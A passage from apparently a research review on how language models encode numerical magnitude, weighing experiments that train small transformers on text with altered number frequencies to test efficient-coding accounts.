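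The method's main weakness is the assumption about ratings, which is harder to defend for numerals than for sweetness. A language model asked how large 47 is can repeat the numeral, and its answers will then be perfectly linear whatever format it uses. Expressions such as "three dozen" would make copying harder, but the model could still convert them to digits before answering.

### Training on altered number frequencies

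None of these tests can separate the effect of a number's size from that of its frequency if small numbers are always the most common. Researchers can separate the two by training models on text with altered number frequencies. If frequency rises as n^0.5 in that text, then under efficient coding a system that maximises information should develop an expansive code with an exponent of 1.5, instead of the compressed code expected from ordinary text. A code made of digit count and leading digit would have the same spacing whatever the frequencies.

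Fu and colleagues showed that such experiments are feasible by training small transformers on 10 billion tokens of web text, with the numbers altered differently for each model. For one model, they replaced the numbers in each passage with those from another passage, and for another, they replaced every number with a random draw from the overall distribution. The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 survived every change. Probes for the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 did much worse after the swap between passages, and no better than guessing after the random replacement.

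These experiments separate frequency from context, but they do not test efficient coding, because the replacements kept the overall frequencies the same. Fu and colleagues also looked for periodic structure, not the spacing of magnitudes. Their results show that random replacement alone destroys much of what a model learns about numbers, so if someone also changed the frequencies, a change in the code might come from the meaningless text. The model trained on random replacements at the original frequencies would be a suitable control. Researchers could instead repeat intact passages that contain large numbers, though this would also change the mixture of topics.

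*The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026) did vary frequency, in agents that learned to send each other messages about quantities from 1 to 5. In one condition, the number of training examples rose from 100 for the quantity 1 to 700 for the quantity 5, and in another it fell from 700 to 100. Message complexity showed no clear relation to the number of examples. The result provides little evidence for or against efficient coding, because the agents were not language models and message complexity does not measure spacing.

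Altering the training text takes more compute than the other designs, because each frequency distribution needs its own model, or several if the researcher wants to know how much the code varies by chance. The models will also be much smaller than the ones whose codes are in dispute. Even a clear result would show only that frequency can change the spacing. Researchers would still need to run a recovery test on the altered models to learn which formats their hidden states could be distinguished from.
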